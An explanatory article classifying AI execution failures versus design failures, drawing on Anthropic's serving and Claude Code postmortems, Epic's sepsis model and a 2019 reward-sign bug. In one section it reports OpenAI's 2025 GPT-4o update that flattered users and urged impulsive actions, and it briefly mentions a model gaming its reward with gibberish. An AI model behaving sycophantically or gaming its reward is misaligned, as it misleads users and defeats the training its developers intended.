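# Execution failures in AI systems: when the objective and the design are right but the operation goes wrong

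## What is an execution failure, and how does it differ from a design failure?

An execution failure is a bad outcome that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces when its developers chose the right objective and a sound design, but something went wrong in carrying the design out. A design failure results from the objective or the design itself, and it would happen even if every part worked as planned. Much of the writing on AI safety deals with design failures, such as systems that learn to pursue the wrong goal. Execution failures are closer to what engineers call bugs and accident investigators call operator error.

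Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that approves or refuses refunds. The shop wants to pay exactly the refunds its policy requires. The developers train the assistant to earn high satisfaction ratings at the end of each chat, because they expect customers who are treated fairly to be happy. The assistant soon approves nearly every claim, because customers who get refunds give high ratings. The shop loses money because the developers trained the assistant toward the wrong goal, not because anything broke.

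Now suppose the developers get this right. They train the assistant on the refund policy and decide that it may approve claims up to $100 by itself but must pass larger ones to a member of staff. Then an engineer updates the settings file and enters the limit in cents, where the software expects dollars. The limit is now $10,000, and the assistant pays a false claim for $4,000 that no employee sees. A badly chosen objective might have caused the same loss, but to fix it the developers would have to rethink what they are training for. Here, someone only has to correct the limit in the settings file.

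The *objective* is the result the people responsible want from the system. The *design* is the set of decisions about how to get it, including the training method, data, rules, limits and checks. *Execution* is everything that puts those decisions into effect, from the training run to the steps the assistant takes on a single claim. A design can be bad while the objective is good. If the developers treat a courier's "delivered" scan as proof that a parcel arrived, the assistant will refuse customers whose parcels were stolen from the doorstep, no matter how well it runs.

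### Where execution goes wrong

Execution can go wrong in training, in serving, and in the steps that a model takes when it acts as an agent.

A language model consists of *weights*, typically billions of numbers. Training adjusts them little by little until the model's output fits the examples and rewards the developers supply. If a faulty script swaps the labels "approve" and "refuse" on a tenth of the shop's training examples, the weights will come out wrong even though the training plan was fine.

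Producing answers for users from a model's weights takes additional hardware and software, called the *serving stack*, which includes the part that decides which machine handles each request. The model produces text in small pieces. For each piece, it computes a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one of them, a procedure called *sampling*. Settings control how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidates. A bad sampling setting, or a request sent to the wrong version of the model, can spoil the answers even when the weights are exactly as the developers approved them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two postmortems about approved models that reached users in a degraded form.

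Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, attributes most real-world AI failures to the data pipelines, routing logic and infrastructure around the model. The article gives no counts, so "most" is an engineer's impression. But it is hard to dispute the narrower point that a model can perform exactly as designed and still do harm because the systems that supply its inputs or manage its versions have failed.

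An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a search function or a payment system. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools. A refund agent may have the right plan (find the order, check the date, apply the policy) but look up order 4417 when the customer wrote 4471. A *slip* is a mistake in carrying out a single step of a correct plan. Researchers have run experiments on long tasks to see how slips accumulate.

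An *operational fault* is the defect in a running system that causes an execution failure, such as a bug, a wrong setting or a misrouted request. Some operational faults crash the program, so somebody notices, but a *silent fault* raises no error message. The mistyped refund limit is a silent fault because the software accepts 10,000 just as it accepts 100.

### Slips, faults and philosophical failures

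The word "slip" comes from the psychology of human error. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason separated slips and lapses from mistakes. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces his definition of slips and lapses as errors that come from "some failure in the execution and/or storage of an action sequence". *Human Error Types* quotes the book's definition of mistakes, which are failures of judgement in choosing an objective or in working out how to achieve it. Reason's "mistake" therefore covers both bad objectives and bad designs.

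A later chapter by Reason, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, gives medical examples. A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and the prescription needs correcting. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake. So has a junior doctor who doesn't know that such patients need an adjustment, and who therefore needs teaching.

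Reason's definition of a slip applies whether or not the plan was good. An execution failure, as defined above, also requires a good plan, because if the plan were bad, correcting the step would not prevent the harm. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason also held that in people mistakes are "much harder to detect" than slips, partly because it is not always obvious what the ideal plan would have been. This may not hold for AI systems, where a fault can go unnoticed in a settings file that nobody rereads.

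*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, an *error* is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a *failure* occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. In the shop, the mistyped limit is the fault. It lies dormant while every claim is under $100. When the $4,000 claim arrives, the fault becomes active and the assistant's records mark the claim as one it may approve alone, which is the error. The failure occurs when the money goes out. Many errors never cause a failure. If an employee cancels the claim before the money goes out, the shop has had a fault and an error but no failure.

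According to the same paper, a service can fail because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The first corresponds closely to an execution failure and the second to a design failure.

The paper also divides faults into development faults and operational faults, according to the phase in which they arise. This is easy to confuse with the distinction between design and execution failures, but the two are different. If a programmer misplaces a decimal point while writing the refund software, that is a development fault, but the design was fine, so the resulting loss is an execution failure. If someone enters a wrong setting after launch, Avižienis and colleagues call it a configuration fault, a common kind of operational fault in their sense. For AI systems, when a fault arose matters less than whether the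 running system departs from the plan, which is why "operational fault" in the wider sense given earlier covers both.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, divides failures to build a benevolent AI into philosophical failure, which is "trying to build the wrong thing", and technical failure, in which the AI doesn't work the way its builders think it does. Philosophical failure concerns the objective, while technical failure mostly concerns the design, although it sounds like execution failure. In the chapter's example of technical failure, programmers train a network to recognise smiling human faces, meaning to use it as a measure of human happiness, and a later, far more powerful system might satisfy that measure with countless tiny pictures of smiley faces. This is a design failure because the code runs as written but the programmers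 misjudged what their method would produce. A mistyped setting has no obvious place in either category. Yudkowsky calls the categories informal and fuzzy, with a thin border between them, and says that both kinds of failure can occur together.

### Wrong information and the Epic sepsis model

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, proposes another division, between imperfect information and imperfect systems. Santoro's main example of imperfect information is a US missile strike in February 2026 that killed 165 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. A preliminary military investigation traced the strike to a targeting database that had listed the school as a military facility for at least a decade. Santoro argues that a human analyst reading the same entry would have reached the same conclusion. An imperfect system goes wrong even when its information is accurate, for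 instance by inferring that all similar vehicles are legitimate targets because one fighter misused a civilian vehicle.

Distinguishing bad information from a bad model helps in deciding whom to hold responsible, since the people who maintain a database are rarely the people who build a model. But it doesn't show whether a failure was one of design or execution. Stale data is an execution failure if somebody skipped regular checks that the rules required, and a design failure of the organisation around the database if nobody had ever planned for checks. The distinction also doesn't cover a request that goes to the wrong model version, which involves neither bad information nor a bad model.

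Santoro's civilian example is a computer program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large hospital records software vendor, sold the program to hundreds of US hospitals. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis (67%) and sent alerts for 18% of all stays, according to figures reported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Santoro blames the hospital's records, because staff had not entered laboratory values and vital signs in time or had put them in fields that the model could not parse. On this reading, the misses came from faulty inputs, and the model's inference was sound.

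The study's researchers explained the discrepancy differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh attributes it to how Epic developed the model. Epic identified sepsis cases in its training data from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model learned to predict that a doctor was about to recognise sepsis, which is little help with patients whose sepsis doctors miss. Epic reported an area under the curve of 76% to 83%. This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 50%. The figure fell to 63% when the researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded the scores of patients whom the model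 flagged only after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a further Michigan study in which the model, restricted to data from before patients received any treatment or tests, was no more accurate than a coin toss.

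Santoro's reading can be checked against a second version that Epic released in 2022, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis and tuned to each hospital's past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Both ran in the same hospitals over the same months, with the new version sending the alerts and the old one running unseen in the background. The new version had a higher area under the curve at every site, ranging from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. If bad record-keeping had been the main problem, a redesign should not have helped this much. Local tuning may have fitted the new version to some of each hospital's charting habits, so poor records could still explain part of the old version's results.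 But most of the evidence points to a design failure with a good objective, like that of the refund assistant that relies on the courier's scan, which more careful data entry would not have fixed. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Is every operational fault a design failure one level up?

A serious objection to the distinction is that the $4,000 loss was a design failure after all, of the shop's controls if not of the assistant. Engineers can be expected to mistype numbers occasionally, so a competent shop would have built software that rejects any limit above, say, $500, or that asks a colleague to confirm the change. The same argument applies to any operational fault, because one can always name a safeguard that would have caught it.

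The objection has good support in the engineering literature. Avižienis and colleagues point out that when a component fails, its failure acts as a fault in the larger system that contains it. They also note that a specification can be faulty because it omits a class of faults that the system ought to tolerate. Reason (2000) contrasts a "person approach" to accidents, which blames individuals for forgetfulness or inattention, with a "system approach", which looks at the conditions people work under and builds defences against their errors. Someone taking the system approach would ask why a single keystroke could cost the shop $4,000.

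This seems right as advice on prevention, since a shop that only deletes the two zeros will probably pay another false claim some day. It is a weaker argument for giving up the distinction, because the two failures still need different repairs. After the mistyped limit, the shop needs to correct a number and perhaps add a check, but it can leave the refund policy and the training alone. In the satisfaction-rating case, adding checks to every settings file would not stop the assistant from giving money away.

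The regress can also run from design back to execution. If the design included a check on the limit, but the engineer who installed the software forgot to switch it on, the missing safeguard is an execution failure. In *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, Chanda and Banerjee (2022) equate errors of omission in AI systems with design flaws and errors of commission with implementation flaws, though they concede that the categories are not "airtight". The forgotten switch does not fit this scheme, because it is an omission in carrying out a sound design. One of their own cases fits better. A driverless shuttle bus in Las Vegas stopped for a reversing truck, as intended, but its design made no provision for sounding the horn, and the truck scraped it.

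It makes sense to specify which system is meant before classifying a failure. The $4,000 payment was an execution failure of the refund assistant and, quite possibly, also a design failure of the shop's procedure for changing settings. Each failure would need its own fix.

### A test, and the sycophancy rollback of April 2025

One way to distinguish execution failures from design failures is to imagine a copy of the system that, in the same circumstances, perfectly carries out what its developers had decided before the trouble began. The case is an execution failure if the copy would have avoided the harm, and a design failure if it would have done the same harm. If the developers had decided nothing on the point, that gap is a flaw in the design.

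A well-documented test case is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began a *rollback* to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

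Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised OpenAI's first statement as thin, compared the fuller account to a good outage postmortem, although the incident was "an AI personality bug" rather than a server crash. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the handling of memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but by OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

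OpenAI's flattering model was a design failure, because following the same training plan perfectly would have produced the same model. OpenAI's account mentions no bug, wrong setting or misrouted request. The objective was sound, since OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the choice of reward signals was wrong. The rollback is consistent with a design failure, because returning to an earlier version removes a bad design just as it removes a bug.

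The test has to be applied separately to the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations and a small user trial looked good, but the company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable results and launched anyway, which it later said was the wrong call. In Reason's terms, the decision was a mistake, meaning a considered judgement that turned out badly, rather than a slip such as pressing the wrong button. The review process was also flawed because it lacked a sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI said it would add such evaluations and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good.

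The case would instead have been an execution failure if OpenAI's engineers had decided to give the thumbs-up signal very little weight and a typing error had multiplied that weight by ten. Users would have met the same flattering chatbot, and the company would still have rolled it back. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need OpenAI's record of the settings it meant to use.

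## How can an approved model reach its users in a degraded form?

Outsiders can rarely compare what a developer meant to run with what it actually ran, but Anthropic has twice published enough detail to allow it. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers bugs in the servers behind Anthropic's Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) covers changes to its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic did not trace the trouble to the model's weights in either case. The answers got worse because of what other software did to the request before it reached the model, or to the model's output afterwards.

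### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a faulty login page. Claude Code is a harness. It adds a system prompt, the conversation so far, and settings such as the *effort* level, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. It then sends all of this with the request to Anthropic's *API*, the interface through which software sends requests to a model.

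Behind the API, a *load balancer* chooses a server. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and also sells access through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, so the same question can take different routes. The server processes the request in a *batch* with other users' requests. The model and the sampling code then produce the answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Claude Code shows the finished answer to the programmer, or runs the tool the model has called and sends the result back as a new request.

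The six problems in Anthropic's two postmortems entered at different points along this path:

| Stage | Problem | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Harness: settings | Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 |
| Harness: conversation history | Repeated clearing of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 |
| Harness: system prompt | New limit on the length of the model's text | April 16 to 20, 2026 |
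| Load balancer | Wrong type of server for short requests | From August 5, 2025, with fixes from September 4 |
| Computing probabilities | High probabilities for tokens that made no sense in context | August 25 to September 2, 2025 |
| Picking a token | Loss of the likeliest token | Late August to September 12, 2025 |

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

On August 5, 2025, the load balancer began mistakenly sending some requests for Sonnet 4, then one of Anthropic's main models, to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of 1 million tokens. A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take in at once. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to the load balancing unintentionally sent many more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.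 Anthropic did not explain why servers configured for long contexts gave worse answers to short requests.

Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were affected much less. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Routing on Anthropic's own service was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some users could therefore get repeated bad responses while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That is far above the share of requests affected even in the worst hour, because each user sends many messages.

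On August 25, while the routing error was still active, Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to its TPU servers. A feature meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 produced such output until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

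Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice in which Anthropic acknowledged a problem with Opus 4.1. The problem lasted 56.5 hours, from the evening of August 25 to the early morning of August 28, and Anthropic blamed a rollout of its "inference stack" (the serving stack). The dates match those of the corrupted output. If this was the same fault, Anthropic withdrew the bad rollout from Opus 4.1 about five days earlier than from Sonnet 4.

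### How the likeliest token disappeared

The remaining bug of that summer came from how computers round numbers. Claude computes its token probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. The part of the TPU that handles lists of numbers works in a 32-bit format, fp32, which keeps about seven. Google's *compiler* for TPUs, XLA, translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. A default setting lets it switch some operations from 16 to 32 bits so that they run faster. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most likely token could use different versions of the same probabilities.

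A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a token can get lost. The refund assistant from the previous section has written "Your claim is" and has three candidates for the next token:

| Token | 32-bit probability | 16-bit probability |
|---|---|---|
| accepted | 0.4005 | 0.4004 |
| approved | 0.4010 | 0.4004 |
| valid | 0.1985 | 0.1982 |

At 32 bits, "approved" is slightly more likely than "accepted". But between 0.25 and 0.5, the 16-bit format can only hold multiples of 1/512, so both probabilities round to 205/512, or about 0.4004. Suppose one step uses the 16-bit numbers to keep only the likeliest token, and breaks ties by choosing whichever comes first in the list. It keeps "accepted" and discards the rest, including "approved". A later step that uses the 32-bit numbers to find the likeliest token can then no longer choose "approved".

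In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the *temperature*, a sampling setting, was zero. At zero the software should always choose the most probable token, so they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision, and on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates) they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that dealt with it. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

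The workaround had been hiding a different bug. Before Claude's sampling code draws a token, it can discard unlikely ones through *top-p sampling*, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires sorting the tokens, which is slow because a Claude model is spread across tens of chips or more that have to exchange their results. Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called *approximate top-k*, which quickly finds the most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable ones, where they should hardly matter. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, the shortcut returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

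That can do much more damage than the error in the rounding example, which only replaced one word with a near-synonym. Suppose the refund assistant's three candidates are "approved" at 0.90, "refused" at 0.07 and "pending" at 0.03. If the sampling code works, nine in ten customers with such a claim read that it is approved. If the shortcut drops "approved", the software rescales the other two to add up to 1, which gives "refused" 0.70 and "pending" 0.30. The assistant then tells seven in ten customers, in a fluent sentence, that it has refused their claim.

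The bug was hard to pin down because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and with whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and rolled back the new code there on September 4. Users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so the company rolled back the code for that model on September 12. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too as a precaution. Anthropic eventually switched to exact top-k, which turned out to be much faster than it used to be.

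All three bugs caused execution failures by the test in the previous section. Anthropic's stated plan was that users should get the same quality whichever platform handles their request, and a system that carried out this plan perfectly would have avoided the harm. Two of the bugs were Anthropic's own errors, one in the routing logic and one in the TPU configuration. The third, the top-k bug, was in a compiler that Anthropic did not write. It appeared through an untested interaction, when engineers correctly fixed one defect and removed a patch that had been hiding two. The load-balancing change of August 29 caused harm only in combination with the routing error, which was another untested interaction.

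### Why the same prompt can give different answers at temperature zero

Anthropic's engineers found that a prompt could work perfectly on one request and fail on the next. Even a healthy serving stack often gives different answers to the same prompt with the temperature at zero, although the software always picks the most likely token and should therefore produce the same answer each time.

The variation starts with the order in which numbers are added. If a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000, it has to round the result, 1,004, to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, so the rounding differences are smaller, but each token takes an enormous number of additions.

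A language model's output can vary with how many other people are using the server at that moment, which no user can know. Their number affects the size of the batch being processed, which can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can work through whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, rejects the common explanation that the variation arises because a GPU runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. The operations that a language model uses to produce text don't normally depend on which calculation finishes first, and a GPU that repeats the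 same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gives identical results down to the last bit.

Thinking Machines measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Every token depends on the text before it, so answers tend to remain different once they diverge. Thinking Machines then replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These repeatable versions are slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with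 the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

Queens is part of New York City, so neither group of answers was wrong. A developer that accepts this kind of variation for the sake of speed has made a design choice, usually a reasonable one, rather than an operational fault. But the variation can still affect whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that responses can differ significantly with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer. A rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows, which affects the model's accuracy.

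The variation also makes real faults harder to confirm. If an engineer resends a prompt that a user complained about and gets a good answer, the server may still have a fault that did not show up this time. Anthropic's top-k bug occurred only at certain batch sizes, so whether it appeared could have depended on how many people were using the server.

### What Anthropic's tests missed in 2025

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also do spot checks and use *canary releases*, in which a small group receives a change first. These checks did not stop any of the three bugs.

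Anthropic blamed this partly on its evaluations, which were too noisy and did not pick up the problems users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A stray Thai word halfway through a solution may leave the final answer intact, and a test that marks only the final answer will record a success. This explains the corrupted output better than the routing error, where a wrongly configured server produced the whole answer. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, to catch errors like the routing one. This suggests that the earlier tests had mostly bypassed the load balancer, which is probably why they missed that error.

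The company's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not sent in as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the faulty answers. The reports they received seemed to contradict each other because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like ordinary maintenance.

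It was also hard to tell early on whether anything was wrong. Willison noted that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish the reports of early August from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late that month. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public notices on the problem, Anthropic described two bugs on September 9 and said both were resolved. On September 12 it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. Its September 17 postmortem listed three bugs. The fix for the routing error was then still being rolled out to Bedrock, six weeks after the error first appeared.

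### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next episode began in the harness. Anthropic's servers and API worked normally throughout, but people who used Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK or Claude Cowork got worse results. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the symptoms to three separate changes.

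Anthropic made the earliest of these changes on purpose. When it brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. For some users, the model then thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests suggested that medium effort would be much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so on March 4 the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users left it at medium. The company called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on April 7.

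Anthropic chose the lower default and the software applied it as intended, so a perfect implementation would have given the same weaker answers. If the choice was a failure, it was a small design failure, and some users were arguably better off with faster replies.

The change of March 26 had a sound design but a bug in the code. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can take into account why it made its previous edits. Resending a long history costs money, so Anthropic keeps a temporary copy of recent requests, called a *cache*. After a period of inactivity the cache expires, and the servers have to process the whole history again. To make that request cheaper, Anthropic decided that when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code would clear the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full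 reasoning.

Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code cleared the reasoning on every turn until the session ended. Each request told the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the reasoning from the current task was lost too. The model kept working with less and less of a record of why it was doing what it did. It seemed forgetful and repetitive to users, and it chose odd tools. The change was meant to save users money, but it probably cost some of them more, because the constant clearing meant that new requests no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic thinks this is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

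This implementation bug is a clear case of an execution failure. If the code had cleared the reasoning once, as planned, the complaints about forgetfulness would probably not have arisen. Anthropic published no measurement of how much the bug lowered the quality of Claude Code's work, but an OpenAI experiment suggests how much a model can lose when its earlier reasoning is discarded. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests on unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and, once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. According to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% under these conditions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and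 had the model's history condensed instead of cut off, the score rose to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. The figures don't transfer directly to Claude Code, because OpenAI changed two things at once and puzzle games are not programming. But they show that the same weights can give very different results depending on what the harness lets the model keep.

The April 16 change came with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Among other measures, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that told the model to write no more than 25 words between uses of tools, and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task needed more detail. The company had tested the change for several weeks and seen no decline. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to see the effect of each. On one evaluation,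 the length limit lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

*GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, an article by Editor J on a small AI news site, claims that this line "had broken" the model's coding. That is too strong for a drop of 3% on one evaluation, although Anthropic described the effect on intelligence as outsized. The company also said that the line did its damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, which makes it an untested interaction. Still, the model received the line that Anthropic meant to send. By the test in the previous section, the line was a design failure that too narrow a set of evaluations allowed. Of the three changes, only the repeated clearing of reasoning caused an execution failure. Users who noticed that Claude Code had got worse could not have told from that which kind of failure was to blame.

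Anthropic's tests missed the clearing bug partly because it appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, which automated tests seldom imitate. The bug also got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and the staff's own daily use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One was running only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the version that customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version.

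The changes also overlapped. From March 26 to April 7, some users had both the lower effort setting and the clearing bug, others had only one, and those who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle had neither. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, three weeks before the clearing bug existed. Overall, as in 2025, quality seemed to decline in a vague way that came and went.

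### Other developers' accounts up to December 2026

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its own coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. A group of engineers had spent a week solely on proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. They found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and removed it. They also found that quality fell each time Codex summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and that users were increasingly relying on this feature.

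The Codex team found a bug whose effects closely resembled Anthropic's corrupted output. Codex restricts which tokens the model may produce, so that its answers follow a required format. A subtle bug in this code led to sequences of tokens that were unusual for the model, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In one example, an English explanation of code ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The engineers also compared the raw tokens that had reached the model over several months and found two extra line breaks around the description of its tools. These turned out to be harmless.

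OpenAI's investigation suggests that some complaints about declining models have no single fault behind them. Some of the change may have come from users' set-ups, which had become more complicated as they connected more outside tools to Codex. OpenAI had reason to play down its own faults, but it published several of them, along with checks that found no problems.

Later disclosures contain much less detail. According to Editor J, the head of Codex announced in May 2026 that his team had fixed two issues that could explain why GPT-5.5 had performed worse in Codex for about 48 hours. He did not say what the issues were, and no postmortem followed. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), and its first notice listed three affected parts of the API but gave no cause. As of early December 2026, no major developer appears to have published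 an account of a serving fault as detailed as Anthropic's April account.

Status pages also use the word "degraded" for a much simpler problem. On November 27, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that an unusual number of requests to the model were ending in error messages. Anthropic deployed a fix within six minutes of the first notice.

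## Can training go wrong when the objective and the method are right?

When Anthropic rolled back its faulty server settings in 2025, the same weights gave good answers again. A fault in training is harder to undo, because its effects stay in the weights after engineers correct the code. The developer can repeat the training from a copy of the weights saved before the fault began, which is expensive, or keep the model and estimate the damage.

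### The flipped sign of 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project that trained language models on human judgements. In one task, the model had to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Paid labelers read four continuations at a time and picked the best. The team used these choices to train a second network, a *reward model*, which gives any continuation a score, *r*. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write continuations with high scores.

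A model that chases *r* alone can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. One of the team's models produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" The team therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the model moves away from ordinary text:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

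Then a *refactor*, a rewrite of code that is supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged, flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole formula would have turned the penalty into a bonus, and the model would have learned to write gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the penalty went on working as intended while *r* was reversed. Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty formula, but this reading fits the result they report. Invented numbers show the difference:

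| Continuation | r | Penalty | Intended (r − penalty) | Whole formula reversed (−r + penalty) | With the bug (−r − penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | **10** | −10 |

Because of the bug, the model received the highest reward for fluent text that the labelers would hate. The labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative, even when its tone was positive. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit content, no matter how innocent the opening passage was.

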